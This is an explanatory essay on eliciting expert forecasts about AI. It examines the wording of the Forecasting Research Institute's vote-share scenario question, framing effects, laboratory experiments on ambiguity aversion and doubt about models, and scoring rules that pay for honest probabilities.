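The researchers did ask for causal effects explicitly elsewhere in the questionnaire. They had respondents estimate how six policies would affect growth and participation, and told them to consider each policy in isolation and ignore the political and other conditions under which a government might adopt it. The median economist thought that paying for displaced workers to retrain would raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point. The scenarios could have included a similar instruction, such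 as to assume that an unexpected technical discovery causes rapid progress while politics, trade and regulation stay as the respondent would otherwise expect. The answers would have been a better basis for estimating how many jobs AI would eliminate, but multiplying them by the scenario probabilities would no longer have given the unconditional forecast.

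## An expert panel's vote on AI scenarios

A few months before the economists' survey, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar set of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers five or six questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The scenario question asked respondents to predict what share of a panel would vote for each scenario. The paper describes the average expert's answer for rapid progress by 2030 as a 23% chance, but someone who predicts that 23% of a panel will vote for a scenario may think its probability is well above or below 23%.

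### Why the researchers asked about a vote

Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as "best matching the general level of AI progress" in a vote the institute plans to hold in December 2030. If the panel has changed a great deal by then, the institute will recruit another with the original mix of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% industry staff and 10% economists.

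No measurement could settle which scenario has come true. The rapid scenario includes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, bespoke cancer cures, and robots that can do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home. If AI is writing such novels in 2030 but robots still can't fix the plumbing, whether progress was rapid is a matter of judgment. Murphy and colleagues wanted to award prizes for accuracy and learn over the years which groups forecast best, so they needed a vote to provide an outcome to score the forecasts against.

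Another question in the same questionnaire had the opposite design. It asked respondents for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would reach each of six levels, ranging from the impact of a leading brand of windscreen wipers to that of the rise of humans. The researchers told respondents that this question was too subjective to resolve, and offered prizes for thoughtful reasoning instead. The answers are plainly probabilities, but it will never be possible to determine which were the most accurate.

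### Vote shares and probabilities

Suppose one forecaster is certain that 30% of the panel will vote for slow progress and 70% for moderate. Another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will vote for slow progress and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both can answer "30%" for slow progress, but the first gives it no chance of winning the vote and the second gives it a 30% chance.

The second forecaster's best answer depends on how the researchers score it. Murphy and colleagues use squared error for questions that ask for a single estimate of a quantity, and their example of such a question also asks what percentage of panelists will agree with something. If the second forecaster answers x, her expected penalty is 0.3 × (100 − x)² + 0.7 × x². This is 3,000 if she answers 0 and reaches its minimum of 2,100 if she answers 30. If the penalty were the absolute error, her best answer would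 be 0, because she thinks that probably nobody will vote for slow progress. Few people will work out their best answer under the scoring rule while filling in a survey.

Even a forecaster who does work it out is reporting an average over possible votes:

expected vote for rapid = P(rapid) × (vote share if progress is rapid) + P(not rapid) × (vote share if it is not)

The next table shows two hypothetical forecasters who give the same answer. "Rapid" here means that progress is rapid in the forecaster's own judgment.

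| | Credence in rapid progress | Vote for rapid if it happens | Vote for rapid if it does not | Expected vote for rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| Forecaster 2 | 30% | 72% | 2% | 23% |

Forecaster 1 thinks a fair number of experts will call progress rapid whatever happens, while Forecaster 2 expects experts to be hard to impress. Their credences differ by a factor of three, but the survey can't show this difference.

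An expected vote share equals the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will vote for the scenario. It equals the forecaster's credence in the scenario only if her two kinds of error about the panel cancel out, as they do when she expects every panelist to judge the scenario as she would.

The researchers learned of the objection through an online forum. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) compared the question with an election forecast. A prediction that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't give his probability of winning the election, which is certainly not 55%. She also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted since the question was asked. The answer should be close to 0% or 100% in almost any future, so a respondent who thinks an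 eruption slightly more likely than not might well answer 100%.

### The correction

The first version of Murphy and colleagues' report gave the averages as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The institute's public announcement went further, dropping the closest-match wording and calling the 23% the chance of a rapid scenario.

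The researchers also counted this among the few questions on which the public expects faster progress than experts do, because the public's average for rapid progress was 26%. The answers don't support that comparison, because a member of the public who thinks experts overestimate new technology could predict that many of them would vote for rapid progress and still think rapid progress very unlikely.

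Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied to Bouchard on the forum and agreed at once that the words about closest match should go back in. Murphy at first defended calling the answers probabilities, arguing that some established scoring methods reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Murphy also said that tying the question to a vote made it possible to reward accuracy. Bouchard and others kept arguing that the answers were predicted vote shares, and by 2 December 2025 the institute had changed both the report and the announcement. In the corrected wording, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best.

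That sentence matches the question, but it may not match what respondents had in mind. An employee of the institute who took part as a forecaster but did not design the survey admitted on the forum that they had read the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes. The instructions may have encouraged other readings. Respondents were first asked for percentages of panelists, then told to select the scenario that "best represents your views", which is their own opinion rather than a forecast of other people's. Three long scenario descriptions followed.

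The written reasons also suggest that some respondents answered with a credence instead of a vote share. Murphy and colleagues printed eight examples, and nearly all of them are about what AI will be able to do. One respondent gives a credence of 35% that AI will be able to do every remote worker's job by the end of 2030. Only one of the eight discusses how people will judge a mixed result, predicting that opinion will stay divided because AI will be excellent at some tasks and strangely bad at closely related ones. Eight selected examples can't show how many respondents misread the question. But if some answered with a credence and others with a vote share, neither the original sentence nor the corrected one describes the average. The researchers dropped another question, on AI in schools, because forecasters had read it in opposing ways, but they kept this one.

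Later surveys used better wording. In the economists' survey, on which Karger and several of the same researchers worked, respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to get the most votes. Their answers were probabilities, though still about how a panel would vote. The economists began answering in October 2025, before Bouchard's post, so her criticism is unlikely to have prompted the change.

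LEAP moved towards asking for probabilities in its eighth round, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panelists gave the probability that, at some time before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert answered 80%. Forecasters can't mistake this probability for a vote share, but the majority threshold means that a small difference in the vote they expect can greatly change their answer. Someone certain that 49% of the panel would agree should answer 0%, while someone certain that 51% would agree should answer 100%.

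That spring, the institute repeated one question from the first round, the unscored one about AI's impact by 2040. It also asked the panel for the date when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. It did not repeat the vote-share question in its original form, and its announcement of the results does not mention a reworded version.

### A true description, the best match and the winning vote

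Even a clearly worded probability must refer to an event. That event could be that the scenario is true as described, only that it fits better than the other two, or that a panel decides it fits better. The table uses three possible worlds to show how one of these events can happen without another.

| The world at the end of 2030 | Scenarios true as described | Best match of the three | Likely vote |
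|---|---|---|---|
| AI has hardly improved since 2025 | None, if AI in 2025 fell short of "slow" | Slow | Nearly all slow |
| AI does research and software as in "rapid", but robots are as in "slow" | None | Open to argument | Split |
| AI far exceeds the rapid description in every respect | Rapid, which has no upper limit | Rapid | Nearly all rapid |

Under the best-match rule, the three scenarios become categories that cover every possible outcome. The slow category includes every world in which progress is slower than in the slow scenario, and the rapid category includes every world in which it is faster than in the rapid scenario. A 28% credence in "slow" is therefore not a 28% chance of robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, because it also covers worlds without such robots.

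The difference matters when somebody multiplies these credences by within-model forecasts. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance of being the best match. She assigns 10 of those points to worlds much like the description, where she expects 4% growth, and 4 points to worlds far beyond it, where she expects 15%. If a questionnaire asks her to assume the rapid scenario, she will probably picture the description and answer 4%. Multiplying by her credence gives 0.14 × 4 = 0.56 points of expected growth, but the rapid category contributes 0.10 × 4 + 0.04 × 15 = 1.0 points. Neither of her answers is mistaken, but they shouldn't be multiplied together, because the forecast covers only the described part of the category that the credence covers.

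The result of a vote depends partly on the panelists' own preferences. In the middle row of the table, it depends on whether they care more about software or robots, and perhaps on how many computer scientists take part. A forecaster who knew exactly what AI would be able to do in 2030 could therefore still be unsure how the panel would vote.

### How demanding is the slow scenario?

Bouchard's first complaint was that the slow scenario is not slow. In that scenario, AI can do about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs, write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, and make a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label. Robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. Bouchard thought this came close to artificial general intelligence. She would have made the lowest scenario one of stagnation or modest improvement, and she worried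 that respondents would raise their forecasts to match such an advanced one.

Murphy answered that the best-match rule covers slower worlds and that the panelists could understand this. Murphy added that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute, similarly argued that if respondents had found the slow scenario very demanding, they would have given it much more than 28%, because every less impressive world counts towards it. He conceded that including an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have been better.

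Tereick's argument is reasonable evidence about how respondents saw the slow scenario, but poor evidence that the list did not influence them, because a high floor that raised everyone's expectations would also have produced a low figure for slow progress. Bouchard said that only a second version of the question, put to comparable people, could show how much the wording mattered. She cited an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events. Murphy replied that this was a problem of measuring very small probabilities, which is fair, since nobody's answers about the three scenarios were close to that small.

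Each side is right about part of the scenario. The wording is lenient in places, since it concerns what AI can do, not how many people use it, and its household robots are slow and need occasional human help. Bouchard compared them with a Metaculus forecast that put reliable, general household robots in 2032, which is a higher standard. The software standard looks closer than it did in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The slow scenario requires success on only about half of the eight-hour jobs. However, test tasks are tidier than freelance work, and they don't measure how well robots do household chores.

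Murphy and colleagues were not consistent about the scenario either. In their summary, they described it as a world "with few improvements in capabilities relative to today", so a reader who saw only the summary would think the experts had given 28% to a plateau. But any respondent who thought the full description required large improvements was forecasting something else.

### How the list moves the answers

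Psychologists have long known that the probabilities people assign depend on which options are listed. In the classic demonstration, *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to divide the failures among the branches. The full diagram had six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh branch for all other problems. People who saw it put 7.8% of failures in that last branch.

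Another group saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three causes a total of 39%, so the second group should have put about 47% in the branch for all other problems. They put only 14% there and spread most of the 39% over the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics also gave that branch too little. This error is called neglect of the catch-all, because people don't allow enough for what the list leaves out.

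Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), proposed a mechanism that accounts for part of this. In five studies, they divided the same set of possibilities differently for different groups and compared the resulting probabilities. They found that people seem to start by giving each listed option an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. This effect, which they called partition dependence, was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but specialists in decision analysis were still prone to it. In the car experiment, cutting the diagram from seven branches to four raises an equal share from 14% to 25%. That alone would raise the figure for other problems a little, but not nearly enough.

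A simple formula shows what this could do to AI scenarios. If a respondent gives a weight w to the equal split among n options, then

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × considered probability

where the considered probability is what she would say if the list had no influence. Suppose w is 0.3 (an invented figure) and her considered probability of rapid progress is 15%. With three scenarios she will say 0.3 × 33.3 + 0.7 × 15 = 20.5%. If the researchers add a fourth scenario in which AI stagnates, she will say 18%. If they instead divide rapid progress into "rapid" and "explosive", her total for the two will be 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 15 = 25.5%. Her opinion of AI is the same in all three cases.

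The LEAP averages of 28%, 49% and 23% differ noticeably from equal thirds, so the respondents can't have relied on the equal split alone. With the same invented weight, the averages without the list's influence would be about 26%, 56% and 19%. This correction is modest, and the answers of experts who have spent years thinking about AI may need a smaller one. The vote-share wording makes the bias harder to detect, because a forecaster who expects the panel to disagree has good reason to predict a divided vote.

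The finding that people neglect a catch-all option is harder to apply here. LEAP offered no such option, but under the best-match rule respondents should add the probability of stagnation to the slow scenario. If they don't think of stagnation because nobody described it, their figure for slow progress will be too low. The scenario labels give them some help, because anyone who reads "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" can see that progress might be slower or faster still. People given the car diagram had no such help, since causes of engine trouble come in no particular order and it takes effort to think of the missing ones. Neglect is more likely for futures that don't fit on this scale, such as a war that cuts off the supply of computer chips after three years of rapid progress.

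### Designs that would separate the judgments

The most direct test of the list's influence is to give different respondents different lists. Half of the panel could see the three LEAP scenarios, and the other half could see the same three with a stagnation scenario below them. If the list has no influence, the average for rapid progress should be about the same in both groups. The middle 50% of the experts' answers for rapid progress ran from 10% to 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 150 experts in each group, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a shift of five points would be easy to detect. Murphy said on the forum that the institute was testing such framing effects within LEAP and would publish the results.

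Another remedy is to ask about the catch-all before showing the list. An interviewer could begin with "How likely is it that AI in 2030 will be hardly more capable than it is today?" and introduce the scenarios afterwards. This makes the respondent consider stagnation, but it also leaves only two options, so an equal share is 50%. Someone with a considered probability of 10% and the same weight of 0.3 on the equal share would say 22%, compared with 14.5% if stagnation were one of four options. Asking first could therefore lead respondents to overestimate stagnation instead of neglecting it. It would be safer to use both orders, with different respondents, and use the gap between the averages to judge how far to trust either.

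Neither remedy turns a vote share into a credence. To get credences, the survey would have to ask respondents for their own probability that each scenario will be the best match, and then for the share of the panel's vote they expect it to get if it is and if it isn't. Forecaster 2 would answer 30%, 72% and 2%. The researchers could not score the first answer, but they could check it against her predicted vote of 23%, since (23 − 2) / (72 − 2) = 30%. In December 2030 they could also score that predicted vote. The extra questions would make the survey longer, and Murphy gave the burden on respondents as a reason for keeping the scenario question short, after the institute had tried versions with an extra section on what AI could already do.

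## Card-deck experiments on doubt about the model

Nobody knows the right growth forecast for a world of rapid AI progress, or whether a survey's list of scenarios includes the one that will happen. Researchers can avoid both problems in a laboratory by using decks of cards as models. If a deck is 75% black, the probability of drawing a black card is 75%, so the correct forecast under that model is known. The researchers also decide which decks are possible and how much participants know about them. They can then measure how much participants dislike not knowing which model is correct, and how much more they dislike the chance that none of the listed models is correct.

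### Ellsberg's urn

The method goes back to a pair of urns that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in a proportion the player doesn't know. The player names a colour, draws a ball and wins a prize if the colours match. Many people prefer to draw from the 50-50 urn, whichever colour they bet on.

No single set of probabilities can justify preferring the known urn for both bets. Someone who prefers it when betting on red should think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If she also prefers it when betting on black, she should think the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion. It conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which people weight the value of each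 possible result by its probability.

A player could treat each of the 101 possible mixtures in the unknown urn as a model and give it a credence. But one of the 101 must be correct, so misspecification is impossible with Ellsberg's urn. Aydogan and colleagues designed a set of decks that allows it.

### Five kinds of deck

Their main experiment, published in 2023, offered 125 students at Bocconi University in Italy bets on five kinds of deck.

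| Deck | What the students knew |
|---|---|
| Half-and-half | Half the cards are black and half are red |
| Known odds | The deck comes from a pile in which half the decks are 25% black and half are 75% black |
| Unknown odds | The pile contains only 25% and 75% decks, in unknown proportions |
| Open list | At least half the pile consists of 25% and 75% decks, in unknown proportions, and the rest may be different |
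| Wholly unknown | The deck comes from a pile of decks of unknown composition |

The known-odds, unknown-odds and open-list decks also had an all-or-nothing version, in which the listed decks were entirely red or entirely black instead of 25% or 75% black. This made eight bets. In each, the student chose a colour and would win €20 if a randomly drawn card matched it, and nothing otherwise. A collaborator who stayed out of the room had prepared the decks, and the students could inspect them at the end.

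The students had no information favouring either colour. If they therefore considered mirror-image decks equally likely, they had a 50% chance of winning each bet. For the unknown-odds deck, for example, the chance was 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5. Each bet was worth €10 on average, and under expected utility theory a student should value all eight equally.

The researchers measured how much each bet was worth to each student by finding its *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment that the student would find as good as the bet. The student made 12 choices between the bet and a sure amount, which started at €0, then rose from €1 to €19 in steps of €2, and ended at €20. If a student preferred the bet to €7 but preferred €9 to the bet, the researchers recorded a certainty equivalent of €8. Her *premium* for the bet was the €2 of the average payoff that she gave up to avoid the uncertainty.

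Comparing premia isolates each kind of doubt. A student's certainty equivalent for the known-odds deck minus that for the unknown-odds deck is what she would pay to avoid not knowing which model holds. Both decks have the same two stages (drawing a deck, then a card) and the same list of models, so only her knowledge of the odds differs. Her certainty equivalent for the unknown-odds deck minus that for the open-list deck is what she would pay to be sure the correct model is on the list.

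Before the session began, a volunteer picked sealed envelopes containing one bet and one line of the list, so any answer could determine a student's payment. The envelopes stayed in view on a board. Each student received €5 for attending, plus whatever her choice on that line paid.

### What the students would pay

The students valued the half-and-half deck at close to its average payoff of €10. The next table shows how many euros less they gave for the other decks.

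| Deck | All-or-nothing version | 25% or 75% version |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Unknown odds | 1.18 | 1.81 |
| Open list | 1.71 | 2.10 |

They gave €2.30 less for the wholly unknown deck, which had only one version. Averaged over the two versions, the premium for not knowing which model holds was €0.84, or 8.4% of the expected payoff, and the premium for possible misspecification was another €0.53, or 5.3%.

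These two percentages add up to 13.7%, but the premium measured directly between the known-odds and open-list decks was 10.5%. For any one student, the parts must add up to the whole. But the researchers dropped 36 choice lists with inconsistent answers, so each average covers a slightly different set of answers. The size of the mismatch suggests that a few students with large premia strongly influenced the averages.

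Most steps on the list were €2 wide, so hardly any student could show a premium of 84 cents. That average could mean that 42% of the students moved down one step and the rest didn't move. When Aydogan and colleagues sorted the students by their pattern of choices, about 20% valued the decks as expected utility theory requires. Another 31% valued the known-odds decks the same as the half-and-half deck and reacted only to unknown odds or an open list. A further 41% reacted to those and to the two-stage presentation, and 8% reacted to the two-stage presentation alone.

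Presenting the chance of winning in two stages mattered more when the arithmetic was harder. In the 25% or 75% version, the students gave up €1.40 because the known chance came in two stages, and another €0.50 because they didn't know the odds. In the all-or-nothing version, which required almost no calculation, the amounts were €0.10 and €1.11. A researcher who compared only the half-and-half and unknown-odds decks would have mistaken much of the students' dislike of two stages for dislike of doubt about the model.

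The evidence on misspecification is weaker. The premium for an open list was €0.50 in the all-or-nothing version and €0.37 in the other. The second figure is significant only at the 10% level, so it could fairly easily be due to chance.

Aydogan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 people at an international congress of actuaries in Berlin, who had an average of 13 years' experience in insurance and finance. The prizes were ten times as large, but only one participant in ten received payment. The actuaries paid no detectable premium to avoid two stages with known odds, but their combined premium for unknown odds and an open list was 13.1% of the expected payoff, somewhat above the students' 10.5%. The actuaries therefore disliked doubt about the model at least as much as the students did, even though they combine probabilities in their work.

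The other follow-up addressed the concern that students may dislike an unknown-odds deck only because seeing it after a known-odds deck makes them feel ignorant. The researchers recruited 740 students online and randomly gave each of them one of the three kinds of two-stage deck. The combined premium was 11.2%. Each student also saw the half-and-half and wholly unknown decks, so the design removed only the contrast between the three two-stage decks.

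For both follow-up samples, the article's main tests compare all three kinds of two-stage deck at once. These tests would detect a difference even if people cared only about unknown odds, so the follow-ups are stronger evidence for the 8.4% than for the extra 5.3%.

### Do people combine the two stages?

Economists use the term *reduction of compound lotteries* for treating a two-stage gamble as a single gamble with the same overall probability, calculated using the law of total probability. If the only people who dislike unknown odds (ambiguity aversion) are those who fail to make this reduction, their aversion may be little more than an arithmetic error, and an elicitor could correct for it by calculating the overall probability for the expert.

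Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, found results that fit this explanation almost perfectly. He showed 142 people in Canada four urns, each holding ten balls that were red or black. The first held five of each colour, and the second held an unknown mixture. The third was equally likely to hold any number of red balls from 0 to 10, and the fourth was equally likely to hold all red or all black balls. Each person bet on a colour in every urn, for a prize of $2 in one round and $20 in the other, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer made a random offer for each bet and bought it if the offer was above the person's price, so people had no reason to ask for more or less than the bet was worth to them.

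In the $20 round, people asked for an average of $8.37 for the bet on the five-and-five urn and $6.66 for the bet on the unknown urn. Across both rounds, only 23 of the 142 people gave the same price for all three urns with known odds, and 22 of those 23 also gave that price for the unknown urn. Of the 114 who priced the unknown urn differently from the five-and-five urn, 113 had failed to combine the stages, since they gave differing prices for the three urns with known odds. Halevy concluded that any theory describing ambiguity aversion should also account for this failure.

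*Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found a much weaker link between being indifferent to ambiguity and combining the stages. Its study of ambiguity used bets for €50 with 115 students in France, 75 of them from an elite engineering school. Most of the students who were indifferent to ambiguity did not combine the stages. Almost a quarter of those who did combine them still reacted to ambiguity, all of them engineering students.

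In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti ran a simpler version of the task at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Their 80 participants came from 49 countries. Berger and Bosetti call them policymakers, though only 43 were negotiators and most of the rest represented campaign groups or did research. The study also tested 189 students. Participants compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with an urn whose mix of red and black was unknown, and with an urn whose balls were all red or all black depending on the toss of a fair coin. They could choose either urn or say they had no preference.

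The table shows how many people in each group combined the stages and how many were neutral to ambiguity, meaning they valued the known and unknown urns equally.

| | Combined the stages | Neutral to ambiguity, whole group | Neutral to ambiguity, among those who combined the stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halevy, 142 people | 16% | 20% | 96% |
| Berger and Bosetti, 80 policymakers | 51% | 28% | 41% |
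| Berger and Bosetti, 189 students | 71% | 21% | 24% |

Among Berger and Bosetti's students, the 24% compares with 13% of those who didn't combine the stages. The difference is not statistically significant.

Halevy's test was harder to pass, which probably explains part of the difference. A person had to work out that an urn with 11 equally likely mixtures offers a 50% chance, and then give three identical prices on a sliding scale. Anyone who could do this was likely to calculate everything. Berger and Bosetti asked only about a coin toss and let people say outright that they were indifferent, so people with no special inclination to calculate could pass.

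Halevy's pricing task may also have created some of the link. In his experiment, 17 people priced all four bets at exactly half the prize. They may have calculated the average payoff or just liked round numbers. Either way, they count as both combining the stages and being neutral to ambiguity. The link remains statistically significant without them, but excluding them leaves only six people who combined the stages.

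Training also matters. The engineers in the French study and the actuaries in Berlin could combine known odds and still dislike unknown ones. Two-thirds of Berger and Bosetti's students had taken a class on decisions under uncertainty. In a 2018 version of their paper, Aydogan and colleagues reported that the link between combining the stages and neutrality to ambiguity tended to disappear when the task was simpler or the subjects more sophisticated. The three teams used different tasks, prizes and subjects, so comparing their results can't show how much each difference contributed.

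Bad arithmetic is still a poor explanation for ambiguity aversion in general. In Berger and Bosetti's experiments, 102 students and 24 policymakers combined the coin toss correctly and still treated the unknown urn differently from the known one.

Berger and Bosetti also included an urn that comes closer to real forecasting. Participants learned about its contents only from the opinions of two "experts", whom the instructions described as experienced, with excellent track records. One expert thought all the balls were red, and the other thought all were black. Among the policymakers, 41 preferred the known urn to this one, 23 were indifferent and 16 preferred the experts' urn. Among the students, the numbers were 118, 59 and 12.

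People's reaction to the disagreeing experts predicted their reaction to Ellsberg's unknown urn much better than their handling of the coin toss did. Of the 23 policymakers who were indifferent between the experts' urn and the known one, 15 were also neutral to ambiguity, compared with only seven of the other 57.

The 16 policymakers who preferred the experts' urn may have trusted one expert more than the other. They could then bet on that expert's colour and expect to win more than half the time. Their choices could therefore reflect a belief about the experts, a liking for uncertainty, or both.

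### Separating belief from attitude

The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, has a separate term for each. In this model, the value of a bet is

V = μ(m₁) × φ(U₁) + μ(m₂) × φ(U₂) + …

Here μ(m₁) is the person's credence in model m₁, and U₁ is the expected utility of the bet under that model's probabilities. The function φ describes the person's attitude to doubt about the model. If φ is a straight line, the formula ranks bets the same way as expected utility theory combined with the law of total probability. If φ rises less and less steeply, as a square root does, a model unfavorable to the bet lowers its value by more than an equally favorable model raises it, and the person is averse to ambiguity.

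The unknown-odds deck with 25% and 75% compositions makes a convenient example. Take a student who values money in proportion to its amount, bets on black and gives each composition a credence of one half. Her expected payoff is 0.25 × €20 = €5 if the deck is 25% black and 0.75 × €20 = €15 if it is 75% black. Let φ be the square root, chosen here only because it is easy to calculate. Then

V = 0.5 × √5 + 0.5 × √15 = 3.055

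A sure €9.33 (3.055²) has the same value, so her premium is €0.67. The real students' premium for unknown odds in this version averaged €0.50.

Her credences alone could not have produced a value below €10. If φ were a straight line and she gave the 25% deck a credence of 60%, she would bet on red and expect 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = €11. Because the students chose their own colours, giving either deck a higher credence than the other could only make the bet more attractive. If they valued this bet below one on the half-and-half deck, the reason must be their attitude to the uncertainty.

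The strength of the attitude inferred from a bet's value depends on what the person believes. A second student bets on black and gives the 75% deck a credence of 60%, but her attitude follows a more sharply curved function, φ(x) = −1/x^(1/4). She values the bet at €9.32, a cent less than the first student. Nobody could tell from these values that the two hold different beliefs.

Researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the students gave mirror-image decks equal credence. Aydogan and colleagues tested the assumption in an additional experiment under the same conditions and found that it held for the group and for individuals. The test is possible because the decks are symmetric. In the smooth ambiguity model, a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from this deck only if she gives the mirror-image decks equal credence, whatever the shape of φ. An expert weighing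 fast against slow AI progress has no symmetric pair of bets to compare and no reason to start from 50%.

The formula also makes it puzzling that students valued the open-list bet at €0.50 less than the unknown-odds bet. In the 2018 version of their paper, Aydogan and colleagues accepted that the open-list deck is formally just the unknown-odds deck with more possible models. If students had treated it that way, an open list should have made the all-or-nothing bet more attractive, because the listed decks are already the most extreme possible and any unlisted deck must be less extreme than at least one of them. With the square-root attitude and equal credences, the unknown-odds bet is worth (0.5 × √20)² = €5. If half the pile is evenly mixed decks, the value rises to (0.25 × √20 + 0.5 × √10)² = €7.29.

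Always assuming the worst deck doesn't explain this either, because both lists include the worst possible deck, which has no winning cards. Perhaps people dislike a list that may be incomplete, in addition to any dislike of the particular models that could be missing. Aydogan and colleagues lean towards this view and suspect the effect is larger outside the laboratory. The students may also have rated the open-list deck lower because its description was longer and vaguer.

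If people dislike an incomplete list in itself, Berger and Bosetti's results could overstate how much people mind not knowing which expert is right, because participants who doubted both experts may have avoided the urn for that reason. Berger and Bosetti recognised that some participants might have doubted both experts and imagined a mixed urn. They argued that this could only make their results understate the dislike of doubt about models, since a mixed urn is less extreme than either expert's opinion.

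### What carries over to forecasters

In all these experiments, subjects chose bets or set prices. The researchers supplied the within-model probabilities and either fixed the credence in each model or inferred it from symmetry. They never asked anyone how likely a model was, so they could not check how well people judge this. The results describe attitudes to doubt about a model, not experts' beliefs.

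The 8.4% is therefore a share of an expected payment, not a correction to apply to a probability. It doesn't show whether a forecast is too high or too low, because a person who dislikes the uncertainty pays less both for a bet on an outcome and for a bet against it. The student with the square-root attitude would pay €9.33 for a €20 bet on black. An elicitor who divided €9.33 by €20 would conclude that she gives black a 46.7% chance. She would also pay €9.33 for the bet on red, so her two apparent probabilities add up to 93.3%. Jabarian (2022) describes an experiment in which people may avoid ambiguity even when the alternative with known probabilities is objectively worse. An elicitor can't infer an expert's credences directly from the bets the expert accepts, and needs a payment scheme designed to recover them.

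The size of the effects may not carry over to AI forecasts either, because all the card bets had a 50% chance of winning and many of the AI outcomes that worry people have probabilities well below that. In a separate study of known odds, Abdellaoui and colleagues found that the chance of winning changed how much people disliked a second stage. When the chance of winning €50 was 11 in 12, subjects valued the bet at €37.74 on average in one stage and €34.72 in one of the two-stage versions. When the chance was 1 in 12, the values were €9.91 and €9.25.

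Expertise could even reverse the attitude. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) propose that people dislike betting on their own relative ignorance, but only when they see the uncertainty as knowable rather than as pure chance. A student facing a hidden pile of cards knows that somebody else has the answer and she doesn't. A specialist who has studied AI for 20 years may feel that she knows more than most people and be willing to bet on her judgment. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge a similar gap between their urns and the decisions policymakers face at work.

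The distinction between the two kinds of doubt is more useful to an elicitor. If people react differently to not knowing which model holds and to not knowing whether the list is complete, a single question about "confidence in the models" will mix the two. It would be better to ask how likely each listed model is to be right and, separately, how likely it is that none of them is. The card experiments don't show that experts will answer the second question well. The researchers told the students outright that the pile might contain other decks, whereas people often neglect what a list leaves out.

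The formula also shows why someone who uses forecasts may need both parts. Suppose a contract pays €20 unless AI causes mass unemployment. Expert A from the opening example gives fast progress a 20% credence, and expects the contract to pay €4 on average if progress is fast and €19 if it is slow. Expert B gives fast progress an 80% credence, and expects €15.20 if it is fast and €19.20 if it is slow. Both forecast a 20% chance of mass unemployment, so both put the average payment at €16. But a minister with the square-root attitude would value the contract at €15.11 if she adopted Expert A's view and at €15.96 if she adopted Expert B's. She couldn't calculate either value from the 20% chance of mass unemployment alone.

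## Paying for honest answers about models

Karger and colleagues paid economists mainly for their time, so a careless forecast earned as much as a careful one. Paying for accuracy would give experts a reason to think hard and report what they believe. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a way to score a single probability. Rewarding the separate parts of a forecast is harder, because a payment can depend only on what the payer eventually observes, and nobody observes how much credence an expert gives to a model.

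### The quadratic scoring rule

Under a proper scoring rule, an expert who wants the highest average payment does best by reporting her true belief. The quadratic rule is the best known. With a top prize of €100, an expert who reports the probability r receives

100 × (1 − (r − x)²)

where x is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she believes the probability is 80%. If she reports 80%, she gets €96 if the outcome occurs and €36 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36 = €84. If she reports 60%, the two payments are €84 and €64, and the average falls to €80. Reporting 100% also earns €80 on average.

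A report that differs from an expert's belief by d costs her €100 × d² on average. A report 20 points from her belief costs her €4, but one five points away costs only 25 cents, so she has little financial reason to decide between 75% and 80%.

### Payment only if the condition holds

The elicitor can use the same rule to pay for a within-model probability. The elicitor asks Expert A how likely mass unemployment is if AI progress is fast, and cancels the payment if progress turns out to be slow. Her answer then affects her income only if progress is fast, so she should give the 80% probability she assigns to mass unemployment in that case.

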